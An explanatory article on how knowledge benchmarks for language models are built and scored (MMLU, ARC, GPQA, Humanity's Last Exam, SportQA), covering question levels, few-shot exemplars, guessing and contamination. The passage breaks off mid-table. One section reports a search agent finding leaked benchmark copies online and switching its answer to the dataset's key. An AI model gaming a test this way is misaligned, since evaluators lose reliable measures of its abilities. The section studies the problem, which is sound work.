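# Question Levels and Few-Shot Development Sets in Knowledge Benchmarks for Language Models

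## The parts of a graded knowledge benchmark

A knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to test a language model's knowledge. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Some benchmarks are graded, meaning their designers sort the questions into levels, each meant to test a different ability. A common scheme starts with recalling facts, moves on to understanding rules, and ends with reasoning through situations in several steps. Many benchmarks also include a few solved examples, often five per subject, which the tester shows the model before the test questions.

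A model may score high on the top level because it understands the subject, but also because of a generous scoring rule, helpful examples, or a shortcut that skips the reasoning. The main problem with graded benchmarks is telling these cases apart.

### Three questions about offside

An item, the basic unit of a benchmark, consists of a question, any answer options, and an answer key, which is the answer the designers count as right. The offside rule in football is a convenient source of items because it has a history, a precise wording, and a reputation for being hard to apply.

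The offside rule stops attackers from waiting beside the opponents' goal for a long pass. *Laws of the Game* (2026), the International Football Association Board's official rulebook, distinguishes an offside position from an offside offence. Leaving aside the hands and arms, an attacker is in an offside position when some part of the body is past the halfway line and ahead of the ball, and is also nearer the goal than the second-last defending player. (The goalkeeper is usually the last one.) Standing there is allowed, but an attacker who is in that position when a team-mate plays the ball commits an offence by then getting involved in play, for instance by touching the pass. The referee stops play and gives the other side an indirect free kick. A player who receives the ball directly from a throw-in, goal kick or corner commits no offence.

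The first item asks for a fact about the rule's history:

> In which year did the number of opponents needed to keep an attacker onside fall from three to two?
> (A) 1866 (B) 1907 (C) 1925 (D) 1990

The correct answer is C. The offside rule changed in all four years, so a vague memory of a change in one of them is not enough to answer the item. The item requires no working out and seems to test factual recall, which means producing a stored fact with little or no transformation.

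The second item is about what the rule says:

> A player is in an offside position when a team-mate passes the ball forward. When does the player commit an offence?
> (A) At once (B) On becoming involved in active play (C) Only on scoring a goal (D) Only if the goalkeeper has left the goal line

The correct answer is B. The question seems to test rule comprehension, which means understanding a rule well enough to say how it applies to a case. It is a weak test because the rulebook contains the words "only penalised on becoming involved in active play", and a model that has memorized them can match them to option B without being able to apply them.

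The third item describes an attack:

> Red 7 takes a throw-in deep in Blue's half. At that moment Red 9 is level with Blue's second-last player. The ball reaches Red 8, who heads it on towards the goal. By then Red 9 has run ahead of the ball and past every Blue player except the goalkeeper. Red 9 collects the header and shoots. Does the referee stop play?
> (A) No, because there is no offside from a throw-in
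> (B) No, because Red 9 was level when Red 7 threw the ball
> (C) Yes, and Blue gets an indirect free kick
> (D) Yes, and Blue gets a direct free kick

The correct answer is C. To reach it by reasoning, a reader has to see that Red 9's position is judged at the moment of Red 8's header, because Red 9 received the ball from Red 8 and not from the throw. Red 9 was in an offside position at that moment and became involved in play by collecting the ball. If the throw had gone straight to Red 9, play would have continued.

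A scenario question like this one describes a concrete situation and asks what follows or what should be done. This item is also multi-hop because it needs several inferential steps, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. The first item is single-hop.

A wrong answer to the third item is harder to interpret than a wrong answer to the first. Someone who picks A knows a true exception but has applied it too broadly, while someone who picks D may have reasoned correctly about the attack and forgotten which kind of free kick follows. A right answer is ambiguous too. If a model's training data included a referees' quiz with this same attack, the item tests recall for that model, whatever its label. SportQA, a sports benchmark, divides its questions into facts, rules and scenarios in much the same way, so these ambiguities matter in practice.

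### Accuracy and the value of a guess

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key, so a near miss earns no credit. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the MMLU benchmark, gives an example from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from the same year. When asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells contain, GPT-3 chose 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, and 23 is the number of pairs.

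Some right answers are luck. The chance level is the score that blind guessing would earn under a given format: 25% with four options, 50% for a yes-or-no question, close to zero when the model has to write a free answer. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *p* of the items and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*

The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, where every item has four options. Solving for *p* suggests that, on this simple model, GPT-3 answered about 25% of the items without guessing. The formula is crude because few test-takers guess blindly. Anyone who can rule out two of the four offside decisions above has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two.

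Adding answer options lowers the score expected from guessing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU with ten options per item, on which models typically score 16 to 33 points lower than on the original. The lower chance level cannot explain all of that drop. Going from four options to ten lowers the expected score by 15 points for a model that guesses on every item, but by only three points for a model that guesses on 20% of items and answers the rest correctly.

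The number of items also affects how precise a score is. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to luck in which items came up, is usually estimated as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) for a score *s* on *n* items. For a score of 25% on 100 items, it is 4.3 percentage points, so a model that scores 30% may well be guessing. For the same score on the 14,079 test items of MMLU, it is less than half a point. A level contains only some of a benchmark's items, so its score is noisier than the total.

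### Splits and exemplars

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their items into separate sets, or splits. A model learns from the training set. Its developers use the validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and they keep the test set for the final score. "Development set" was long another name for the validation set, but in benchmarks for language models it often refers more narrowly to a few-shot development set. This is a small, fixed set of solved items, kept apart from the test set, for use as examples in the prompt, the text the model receives.

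MMLU has five development items for each subject, 1,540 validation items and 14,079 test items. (These add up to 15,904, four short of the paper's total.) It has no traditional training set because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what models had learned from reading, much as a law student learns more from books and lectures than from practice exams. Practice questions were also limited, with fewer than 5,000 available for the American multistate bar exam. When they did train a smaller model, RoBERTa, on about 2,000 extra law questions, it scored only 32.8% on the law items. Additional training on 1.6 million case summaries raised its score to 36.1%.

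Keeping the test set separate is harder than it used to be because language models train on web text, which can include test items or their answers. This problem is known as contamination. MMLU's questions came from the web, although most of the source pages kept the answers elsewhere.

A solved item that appears in the prompt is an exemplar. Testing with none is zero-shot, and testing with five is five-shot. A five-shot MMLU prompt on football rules, if MMLU had such a subject, would go together like this:

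1. An opening line announces multiple-choice questions, with answers, about the rules of football.
2. Five exemplars follow. Each gives a question, its four options and the letter of the right one. One might concern corner kicks and another the length of a match.
3. The test item comes last, say the attack by Red 9, with its options and then the word "Answer:" with nothing after it.

A language model continues a text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. The exemplars affect the model only while they are in the prompt and do not retrain it. Comparing the four probabilities always yields a letter, even when the model does not know the answer. It also gives the model no room to write out its reasoning, which hardly matters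 for a question that asks for a date but could matter a good deal for Red 9.

The format is still in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports five-shot MMLU results for the company's base models, along with results on other benchmarks that use zero to 25 exemplars.

### MMLU and its schooling levels

MMLU, which set the pattern for much of the later work on knowledge benchmarks, has 57 subjects in the sciences, the humanities, the social sciences and a mixed group that includes medicine and accounting. Graduate and undergraduate students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. Some were practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others came from undergraduate courses or material for readers of Oxford University Press books.

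Hendrycks and colleagues found that workers without special training, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. They estimated that experts would score 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where figures existed and educated guesses where they did not. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the strongest models in 2026 score above 90%. This is not far below the 94% at which the trend line in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) flattens out.

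Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. By their index, 29 of 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation. They do not treat saturation as bad in itself, because on a valid test it may mean that models have mastered the task. If the test is not valid, the similar scores hide real weaknesses.

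MMLU's levels are little help in deciding between those readings, because they are based on where a question came from. High School Psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, which American students take for college credit. Professional Psychology draws on practice questions for the psychologist licensing exam. Of the 57 subjects, 25 have a schooling level in their names: 14 High School, six College, four Professional and one Elementary. The other 32, including Astronomy and World Religions, have none. Only mathematics appears at three levels.

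Labeling questions by schooling level is practical because exam boards have already set the standard and human results sometimes exist for comparison. But the level does not show what kind of thinking a question requires, and a high school question can take more steps than a professional one. One Professional Psychology item asks which technique is most likely to bring an immediate improvement in a child who hits others and rips up schoolbooks. Although it looks like a scenario, a reader who remembers the textbook finding can answer it in one step. A High School Mathematics item has three lights that blink every two, three and five seconds, and asks how many times they blink together during a seven-minute dance, counting the start and the end. The solver has to find the common interval of 30 seconds, divide 420 seconds by it, and add one for the start, which makes 15.

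GPT-3's scores did not follow the order of school levels either. It scored 47.4% on College Medicine and 35.0% on College Mathematics, but 29.9% on Elementary Mathematics. The gap between the two mathematics scores is weak evidence, because a score of 35% on 100 items, the smallest test set MMLU allows for a subject, has a standard error of almost five points. The gap between College Medicine and Elementary Mathematics is much too large to be explained by sampling error. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were scientific or technical subjects that rely on mathematics or calculation. They suspected that the model picked up declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so) more readily than procedural knowledge (knowing how to do it).

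They illustrated the suspicion with two prompts. GPT-3 correctly completed a sentence about the order of operations in arithmetic: parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition, subtraction. But when given (1 + 1) × 2, it answered 3 instead of 4, which is the result of ignoring the parentheses and multiplying first. So GPT-3 could state the rule but did not reliably apply it.

The two prompts illustrate GPT-3's gap between knowing a rule and applying it, like that of someone who gets the second offside question right but lets Red 9's shot stand. Two prompts are too few to measure that gap, and the low score on Elementary Mathematics could partly reflect trouble with reading word problems. GPT-3's weaknesses also went beyond procedure, as it did badly on Professional Law and on a set of everyday moral judgements. The slip itself is out of date, since *DeepSeek-V4* lists scores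 above 90% for its base models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but the distinction between knowing a rule and applying it still holds.

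## Questions that cannot be answered by looking something up

Testing whether a model can apply a rule as well as state it requires questions whose answers the model cannot copy from anywhere. Designers call such questions "Google-proof" or "non-searchable", but both terms conflate three separate claims.

### What "beyond retrieval" means

Saying that a question cannot be answered by looking something up can mean three things. The answer may not be written down anywhere. It may be written down, but a particular person or search program fails to find it. Or the model may be unable to recall it from training. One of these can be true when another is not. A result in a thesis that nobody has scanned is written down, but a web search will not find it. A historian with a search engine may fail to find a standard result in organic chemistry because they do not know what to type, while a model trained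 on the textbooks can recall it.

A question about an obscure fact can have an answer that is unwritten, unfindable and unknown to every model, and still take no reasoning. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) includes a sample question about how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. An anatomist who has read the right paper knows the number, and anyone else can only guess, however clever they are. If the only person who had counted the tendons had never published the number, the question would meet all three descriptions and still test recall.

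An application problem can be easy even when its answer can't be looked up. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) includes an item in which a student notices that a bicycle goes faster on a smooth road than on a rough one, and the question is why. The answer is that the smooth road has less friction. Probably no document mentions this student, but most children can answer the question by applying one familiar idea.

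A usable definition has to exclude the tendons and admit the bicycle. An item is beyond retrieval, for a given answerer and a given body of text, if two conditions hold:

1. Neither the text nor the answerer's memory contains a statement of the answer that needs only copying or rewording.
2. The answer follows from things that the text or the memory does contain.

The tendon question fails the second condition. The bicycle question passes both, unless the answerer has seen that item before. The definition does not depend on difficulty, which is how often a stated group gets an item wrong. The definition is also relative, so an item can stop being beyond retrieval once somebody posts the solution.

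Nobody can inspect a model's memory well enough to check the first condition directly, so designers instead have a program, a person or a model try the question, and keep the question if the attempt fails.

### ARC and two simple programs

Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) from 7,787 multiple-choice science questions. The questions came from school tests for children aged about 8 to 13, and most have four options. The 2,590 questions that two simple programs both answered incorrectly became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set.

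The first program looks for a sentence that states the answer:

1. It joins the question to one of the options and sends the result to a search engine covering about 50 billion words of web text.
2. It takes the best-matching sentence that shares at least one meaningful word with the question and one with the option, and records the engine's score for that sentence.
3. It does the same for the other options and picks the one with the highest score.

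The second program ignores sentences and measures association. It asks how often a piece of the question and a piece of an option turn up within ten words of each other, compared with how often they would do so by chance. The measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the two pieces occur together, and *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*) is what that probability would be if they were independent. Suppose "barometer" appears in one stretch of text in 10,000 and "pressure" in one in 100. If they were independent, they would occur together in one stretch in a million. If they occur together in one in 20,000, the ratio is 50 and the association is strong. The program averages PMI over all pairs of phrases from the question and the option, then picks the option with the highest average.

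Both programs correctly answer "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", so the question went into the Easy Set. Both miss a question about which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but no sentence in the web text said so, and "mineral" often appears with wrong options such as "hardness".

Sorting by school grade would not have produced this split, since eighth-grade questions make up 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set. The programs divided the questions by something that the examiners' levels did not capture. Clark and colleagues tested several further systems, including neural models that did well on other benchmarks. None scored significantly above chance on the Challenge Set, while most scored between 50% and 61% on the Easy Set. These results support the filter less strongly than they appear to, because nearly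 all the systems began by retrieving sentences with a similar search, as Clark and colleagues point out, and so inherited the first program's failures.

The retrieval program's score also depends on the text it searches. It scored 1% on the Challenge Set with its original web text, where ties earned it a little partial credit, and 20% with a new collection of 14 million science sentences. That is still below the 25% expected from guessing, but it shows that the near-zero score was partly due to the original collection of web pages.

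The new collection contained relevant knowledge for about 95% of the Challenge questions in a sample that Clark and colleagues examined, but that knowledge was often spread across several sentences. For example, one question asks what will prompt an animal's fight-or-flight response, and the answer is competition for food. Some sentences in the collection describe competition as a threat to a species, and others describe threats as triggers of the response. Combining them to reach the answer takes two steps, which is what designers of multi-hop questions want.

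*A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018) found that simple searches returned irrelevant sentences even though the collection often contained sufficient supporting text. When people picked out the relevant sentences, a neural reading model's score rose by 42 points, so much of that model's difficulty was in finding the right passage. Some questions in ARC's Challenge Set do need reasoning, but a question's inclusion shows only that two programs from before 2018 failed to find the answer.

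### GPQA and people with a search engine

People search far better than those programs did. GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that Rein and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses people as the filter. Its designers compared experts in a question's field with skilled people from outside it, who could use the web.

When the experts reach the keyed answer, that is evidence that the question has an answer and that the key is right. If capable outsiders with a browser still get the question wrong, this suggests that the answer is not on a page they could find and recognise. ARC's programs could provide only this second kind of evidence, and in a weaker form. Comparing the two groups also guards against bad questions, since both groups should get a garbled question wrong.

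Comparing experts with outsiders gives weaker evidence about reasoning than the label "Google-proof" suggests. An outsider may fail because the question takes several steps, or because only a specialist would know how to turn its vocabulary into a search. An expert may succeed by working the problem out or by remembering a lecture. The comparison therefore tests whether a certain kind of person can find the answer, but not whether a model has memorized it.

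In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search-based systems on GPQA with and without web search, and the scores barely changed. They infer that models can solve most GPQA questions with their own capability. This seems right, but that capability includes everything the models memorised in training, so the scores without search could come from reasoning or from recall.

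### Humanity's Last Exam and the models themselves

Humanity's Last Exam, often shortened to HLE, uses leading models as the filter. Phan and colleagues, working at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, describe a process with four stages:

1. A contributor submits a question with its answer and a detailed solution. Nearly 1,000 experts took part, with co-authorship and a $500,000 prize pool as incentives.
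2. Software puts the question to several models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with a short written answer has to defeat them all. For a multiple-choice question, one model may be right, in case it guessed. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees give each question one to three reviews and help its author improve it. Organisers and trained reviewers then choose the best.
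4. After release, the organisers flagged any question that a model answered correctly with search and incorrectly without it. They checked these by hand and removed the ones that were easy to find.

The public set has 2,500 questions, 24% of them multiple-choice. The organisers keep a private set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public one.

The second stage removes questions the models could answer from memory or by reasoning, and the fourth removes questions whose answers are easy to find by searching. No stage requires that the answer follow from other knowledge. The guidance for reviewers allows trivia if it is hard enough, which is why the hummingbird question was included.

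The filter also lowers the first scores. GPT-4o and o1, which had both served as filters, scored 2.7% and 8.0%. They scored above zero only because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. o3-mini, which was not a filter, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design and warn that small changes near zero mean little.

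### What a filter built on failure lets through

A model can miss a question because the reasoning is too hard for it, but also because the fact is obscure, the wording is odd, or the answer key is wrong. A filter that keeps every question the model misses keeps all of these. Questions with wrong answer keys are a particular problem because a good model will almost certainly be marked wrong on them.

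Some arithmetic shows how fast they build up. Let *f* be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key and *m* the share of sound questions that the models miss. If the models never happen to match a wrong key, the share of faulty questions among those that pass the filter is

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) *m*)

If 4% of submitted questions have wrong keys and the models used as a filter miss a fifth of the sound questions, 17% of the surviving questions have wrong keys. If better models miss only one sound question in twenty, the figure rises to 45%. These inputs are invented, but stronger filter models do leave more work for human reviewers.

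Phan and colleagues did not expect HLE's reviewers to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes. In July 2025, Skarlinski and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse argued that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of step-by-step solutions to physics problems, started with 144 text-only HLE physics questions that ask for an exact answer. It removed nearly a third of them, such as requests for the exponents in little-known theories, because they needed no multi-step physical reasoning. Of the 99 left, 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. These results cover only one subject, but they show that HLE's filter let in both recall questions and faulty reference answers.

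Phan and colleagues accept that a question which merely stumps models may be a poor one, and say this is why they used human review. After release, they paid for error reports and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full. After two audits of 200 questions each, with fixes in between, they estimated that experts dispute 15.4% of the public set.

They argue that the FutureHouse figure depends on how disagreement is counted. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18%, but it rose to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can hardly check, and some multiple-choice items ask only for the most plausible option.

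The point about single reviewers is fair, and their use probably explains part of the gap between 18% and 30%. The appeal to unpublished experiments is a weaker defence of HLE as a reasoning test. As with the uncounted tendons, a model may reason as well as anyone could and still miss an answer that only the experimenter can confirm. The replies are better evidence that most answer keys are sound than that the questions require reasoning.

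The disputed keys also roughly limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If all 15.4% were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 85%. Some of the disputed keys may be right, so the real limit is probably higher, but a score close to 100% on an uncorrected set would be a reason to suspect that the model had been exposed to the answer key.

### Finding the answers during the test

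A model with a browser may be able to find a benchmark's answers online. Many benchmarks are on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, and anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload an open copy. A model that searches for the text of a question may then find the question and its answer together. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes finding answers this way from contamination of training data, because it can happen even when a benchmark is newer than the model.

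Han and colleagues ran three Perplexity systems on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and searched the logs for Hugging Face copies of the test items. The systems found such copies for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA runs. In one log, the system compared its own answer with the one in the dataset and switched to the dataset's answer.

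Han and colleagues tested whether the leak helped by blocking Hugging Face and rerunning the leaked questions, since higher accuracy on those questions might only mean that they were easier. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%, which amounts to at most half a point on the whole of HLE. That could separate two models with nearly equal scores, but it could not explain why search roughly tripled the score of one system, Sonar Deep Research.

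Most of that gain came from elsewhere on the web. Some of it must have come from legitimate research, because the systems still did much better with search than without it when they could see only pages from before the benchmark's release. They improved further when they could also see later pages, which may include copies and discussions of the questions. The experiment cannot show how much of this further improvement is due to leakage.

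Leakage can be far more common on older benchmarks. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked beyond Hugging Face to exam-preparation sites and forums. They distinguished three kinds of leak, in which the search returns pages about the benchmark, text containing the question without its answer, or the question and answer together. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open system from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks.

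On MedMCQA, a large and widely copied set of medical exam questions, the system retrieved the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy was about 97.5% when it found the answer and 84.4% when it found only pages about the benchmark. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. Their comparison assumes that the groups of questions are equally hard, but accuracy was only 61.7% when the system found the question without the answer, which casts doubt on that assumption. It is safer to block the source and rerun the same questions, as Han and colleagues did.

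These findings mean that a search that fails to find an answer today may succeed later. Chen (2026) notes that a benchmark's difficulty can change as people add, edit or remove web pages. The check for searchable questions in HLE held only for the search tools used and the days it was run. Wang and colleagues recommend sealed test environments, published search logs, and private or freshly generated questions.

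### Scores in late 2026

By September 2026 the best models had nearly run out of room on GPQA Diamond, a more strictly screened subset of GPQA, but not on HLE. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model of that name, gives these figures, each the best result at any reasoning effort:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | HLE, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | – |
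| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% |

Scores in the GPQA column span 3.4 points. A score of 95% on all 448 GPQA questions would have a standard error of one point, and the error would be larger on Diamond, which has fewer questions, so the ranking within that column means little. The scores show that these models reliably answer questions that capable people got wrong even with a search engine. It is harder to say whether the models do this by reasoning, because the questions have been public since 2023 and may be in their training data.

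The order changes on HLE, where GPT-6 Astra comes last of the four models with a score. Tools can include web search, in which case a "with tools" result depends partly on which sites the tester blocked. Other test conditions also differ. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, from an independent evaluator, puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.1%, six points below the figure in OpenAI's table, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.4%. Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself show an ability to do research.

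Refusals can affect scores more than anything described above. Claude Fable 5 declines some science questions under Anthropic's safety policies, and a tester can let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them instead. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the evaluator Vals AI recorded 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the declined questions and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures.

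## Facts, rules and scenarios: the three-level design

SportQA, a 2024 benchmark of 70,592 multiple-choice questions about sport, sorts its questions into three levels by the knowledge they require. Level 1 covers facts and history, such as who won a particular Olympic event. Level 2 covers rules and tactics, which the designers expect a keen fan to understand. Level 3 covers match situations and is meant for specialists with years of experience.

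SportQA's scheme is more ambitious than MMLU's schooling levels because each label is meant to identify what a question tests, and it can be wrong. If the labels are right and nothing else changes between levels, a drop in a model's score shows the level at which its understanding fails, but SportQA doesn't meet either condition very well.

### How the designers built the levels

Level 1 has 21,385 items from five older question sets. Three of these (TriviaQA, QUASAR and HotpotQA) have free-answer questions, so the designers had to add wrong options. A program generated most of these based on the type of answer: other sports for a sport, neighbouring periods for a date, similar places for a place, and names from a library of athletes in the same sport for a person. Where these rules did not fit, student-athletes wrote the wrong options. The fourth set, KQA Pro, already had options, and the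 true-or-false questions of the fifth, BoolQ, became items with two options.

The wrong options affect how much a test-taker needs to know. One Level 1 item asks in which sport Sonja Henie, later a Hollywood star, won Olympic gold. The options are tennis, gymnastics, ice skating and swimming. Someone who knows only that Henie competed in the Winter Olympics can pick ice skating, because the other three are summer sports.

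Level 2 has 45,685 items on 35 sports, from football to skateboarding. The designers built them from Wikipedia in four steps:

1. Reviewers sorted Wikipedia's content by sport and marked the important points about rules, tactics and history.
2. They turned these points into questions. Some came from templates with blanks, such as "What is the official rule of [aspect] in [sport]?", and others they wrote by hand.
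3. A program supplied wrong options for the template questions from a library for each sport, which included athletes' names and tactics. Experts wrote the wrong options for the handwritten questions.
4. Reviewers compared each question with its source and removed outdated or irrelevant material.

Level 3 is much smaller, with 3,522 items on football, basketball, volleyball, tennis, table tennis and American football. Coaches first proposed "assessment angles", or topics worth testing. Those for basketball range from the size of the court to how a referee should choose a viewing position. Student-athletes then wrote every question by hand. The items are multiple-select, so one or more of the four options may be correct and the test-taker has to choose every correct one.

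Each Level 3 sport has single-hop and multi-hop items, and the designers divided both kinds into easy and hard by how complex the scenario is and how many pieces of knowledge the answer combines. "Hard" is therefore a judgement about what a question requires, and it may not match how often people or models get the question wrong. This distinction is easy to overlook. *A Survey of Large Models in Sports* (2026), for example, describes all three levels of SportQA simply as difficulty levels.

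The reviewers were 36 college athletes from the United States and China with at least eight years of training. The designers interviewed each candidate using ten examples from every level, asked for sample questions, and trained the people they hired. The reviewers knew their sports well, but each of them read nearly 2,000 questions if they split the work evenly and each question had one reader. They also wrote many of the questions, and writers tend to miss their own mistakes.

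Some SportQA questions still contain errors. *Sports Intelligence* (2025), a later study that tested newer models on SportQA, includes a Level 3 basketball item whose main question gives the standard team size as five. The first sub-question asks for the standard number of players in a team during a game, and the answer key gives 13. A model answered five, and the study classed this as inaccurate recall. The second sub-question gives a professional team eight substitutes, while another Level 3 item gives a team seven. Each number may be correct for some league, but neither question names the league.

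### Questions that do not fit their labels

Level 2's title refers to rules and tactics, but the designers acknowledge that the level also contains history. Five of the ten example templates they print concern history or facts, including one about who first achieved something in a sport. The mix of history or fact questions and rules or tactics questions in the finished items varies by sport. The published Level 2 scores combine both kinds, so a model could score well largely by knowing sports history.

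The five Level 2 boxing items that the designers use as exemplars show how loose the category is:

- The first asks what happens when an accidental foul injures a boxer after enough rounds have passed. The fight goes to a decision, so this is a question about a rule.
- The second describes a defensive move and asks for its name, which is slipping.
- The third asks what the Filipino martial art that includes boxing is called.
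- The fourth asks what a "door policy" at events decides. The answer is who gets in and at what price.
- The fifth asks which of four boxers is not widely known for the bolo punch, a looping blow.

Of the five boxing examples, only the first concerns a rule of the sport. The second is about vocabulary, the third and fifth are about facts, and the fourth is hardly about boxing. Five items are too few to estimate how common such questions are among all 45,685, but they are the examples a model is given before it is tested on boxing.

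Level 1 also includes questions about rules. One asks how many points a touchdown scores, and another asks which sport uses a pitch with certain minimum and maximum dimensions. The touchdown question would fit Level 2 at least as well as the one about the martial art. Both questions are in Level 1 because they came from the older question sets.

Even a Level 2 question that really is about a rule may need only recall. The answer to the offside question, for example, repeats the rulebook. The designers started from statements in Wikipedia, which language models are commonly trained on, so a model can probably answer a typical item from memory.

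The wrong options can make up for some of this. In one item, a basketball player dribbles, stops and starts dribbling again, and the test-taker has to choose what the referee should call. The correct answer is double dribble, but travelling is also an option, so the test-taker has to tell two similar violations apart. This requires some comprehension, although the description is very close to the definition of a double dribble.

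Level 3 has the opposite problem, because some of its items need little knowledge of sport. In one item, the solver has to name the winner of a volleyball match from the scores of all five sets. The item also explains how many points a set takes, that a team must lead by two, and that the match is the best of five. A reader who has never heard of volleyball can therefore work out that Team A won by three sets to two. The item tests reading and counting, which are worth testing but are not the expertise the designers had in mind. It also has the single-hop label, although the solver has to find the winner of each set before counting how many each team won.

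Other Level 3 items contain no scenario. The item about seven substitutes asks how many players a basketball team has on court and how many substitutes it has, which would fit in Level 1. Another asks why a football match might need a mediator. GPT-4 took the mediator to be the referee and chose both enforcing the rules and resolving disputes, but the key accepts only resolving disputes. That item depends on the meaning of an unusual word. A low score on Level 3 can therefore include failures unrelated to reasoning through a match situation.

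### The scores on Levels 1 and 2

SportQA's designers tested four models in three ways. Two of these used chain of thought, which is written step-by-step reasoning that a model produces before its answer. The designers report that every model did best on Level 1 and got gradually worse on Levels 2 and 3. Their own results do not bear this out for the first two levels. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers on Level 1 and then on Level 2:

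| Model | No exemplars, chain of thought | Five exemplars, answers only | Five exemplars, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13b | 50.9 / 52.3 | 42.8 / 48.0 | 48.7 / 51.5 |
| PaLM 2 | 59.4 / 48.3 | 64.9 / 56.6 | 66.2 / 57.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0 / 51.0 | 74.7 / 68.1 | 72.0 / 66.5 |
| GPT-4 | 80.6 / 69.0 | 80.2 / 77.2 | 85.6 / 78.8 |

Llama2-13b, a small model from Meta, did better on Level 2 than on Level 1 in all three settings, and GPT-3.5 did so without exemplars. The designers used 2,000 questions from Level 1 and 2,243 from Level 2, so the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Gaps of 1.4 and 2.0 points could easily be luck, and one of 2.9 points is borderline. Llama2-13b's gap of 5.3 points with five exemplars is too large to dismiss as luck. These estimates are rough because the designers report the best result from several runs.

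The answer formats make the reversal more surprising. Every Level 2 item has four options, while some Level 1 items have two. If a fifth of the Level 1 items had two options, blind guessing would score 30% on Level 1 and 25% on Level 2, so a model that guesses often should have an advantage on Level 1. One possible explanation for Llama2-13b's results is that many Level 1 facts are obscure, such as the year in which the stadium for a 1932 football final opened. A small model may never have learned them, whereas the basic rules of popular sports appear repeatedly in its training text.

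The Level 2 average also depends on how the designers chose the test questions, because they tested a larger share of the items in sports with few items. Football and the combined rugby and American football group make up about two-fifths of the items but only about a sixth of the test questions. This made little difference to GPT-4's best Level 2 score, which would be 78.2% instead of the reported 78.8% if each sport were weighted by its number of items.

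Later in 2024, *Sports Intelligence* (Yang, Xia and colleagues) tested six newer models in four settings each. Level 1 scores were higher than Level 2 scores in 22 of the 24 comparisons, so the expected order mostly holds for these stronger models. The two exceptions were Gemini models with five exemplars. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 66.8% on Level 1 and 60.0% on Level 2 without exemplars or chain of thought, but 49.0% and 66.9% with exemplars that gave only answers. Adding five exemplars to a prompt doesn't remove knowledge from the model, so its low score on facts must partly reflect how it responded to the prompt.

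The size of the gap also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on facts (Level 1) than on rules when it reasoned step by step without exemplars, but only three points higher when it saw five exemplars with answers. All of these models are now old, and their scores are useful mainly as evidence about the benchmark.

Even a steady decline from level to level would be hard to interpret, because much else changes along with the label:

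| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
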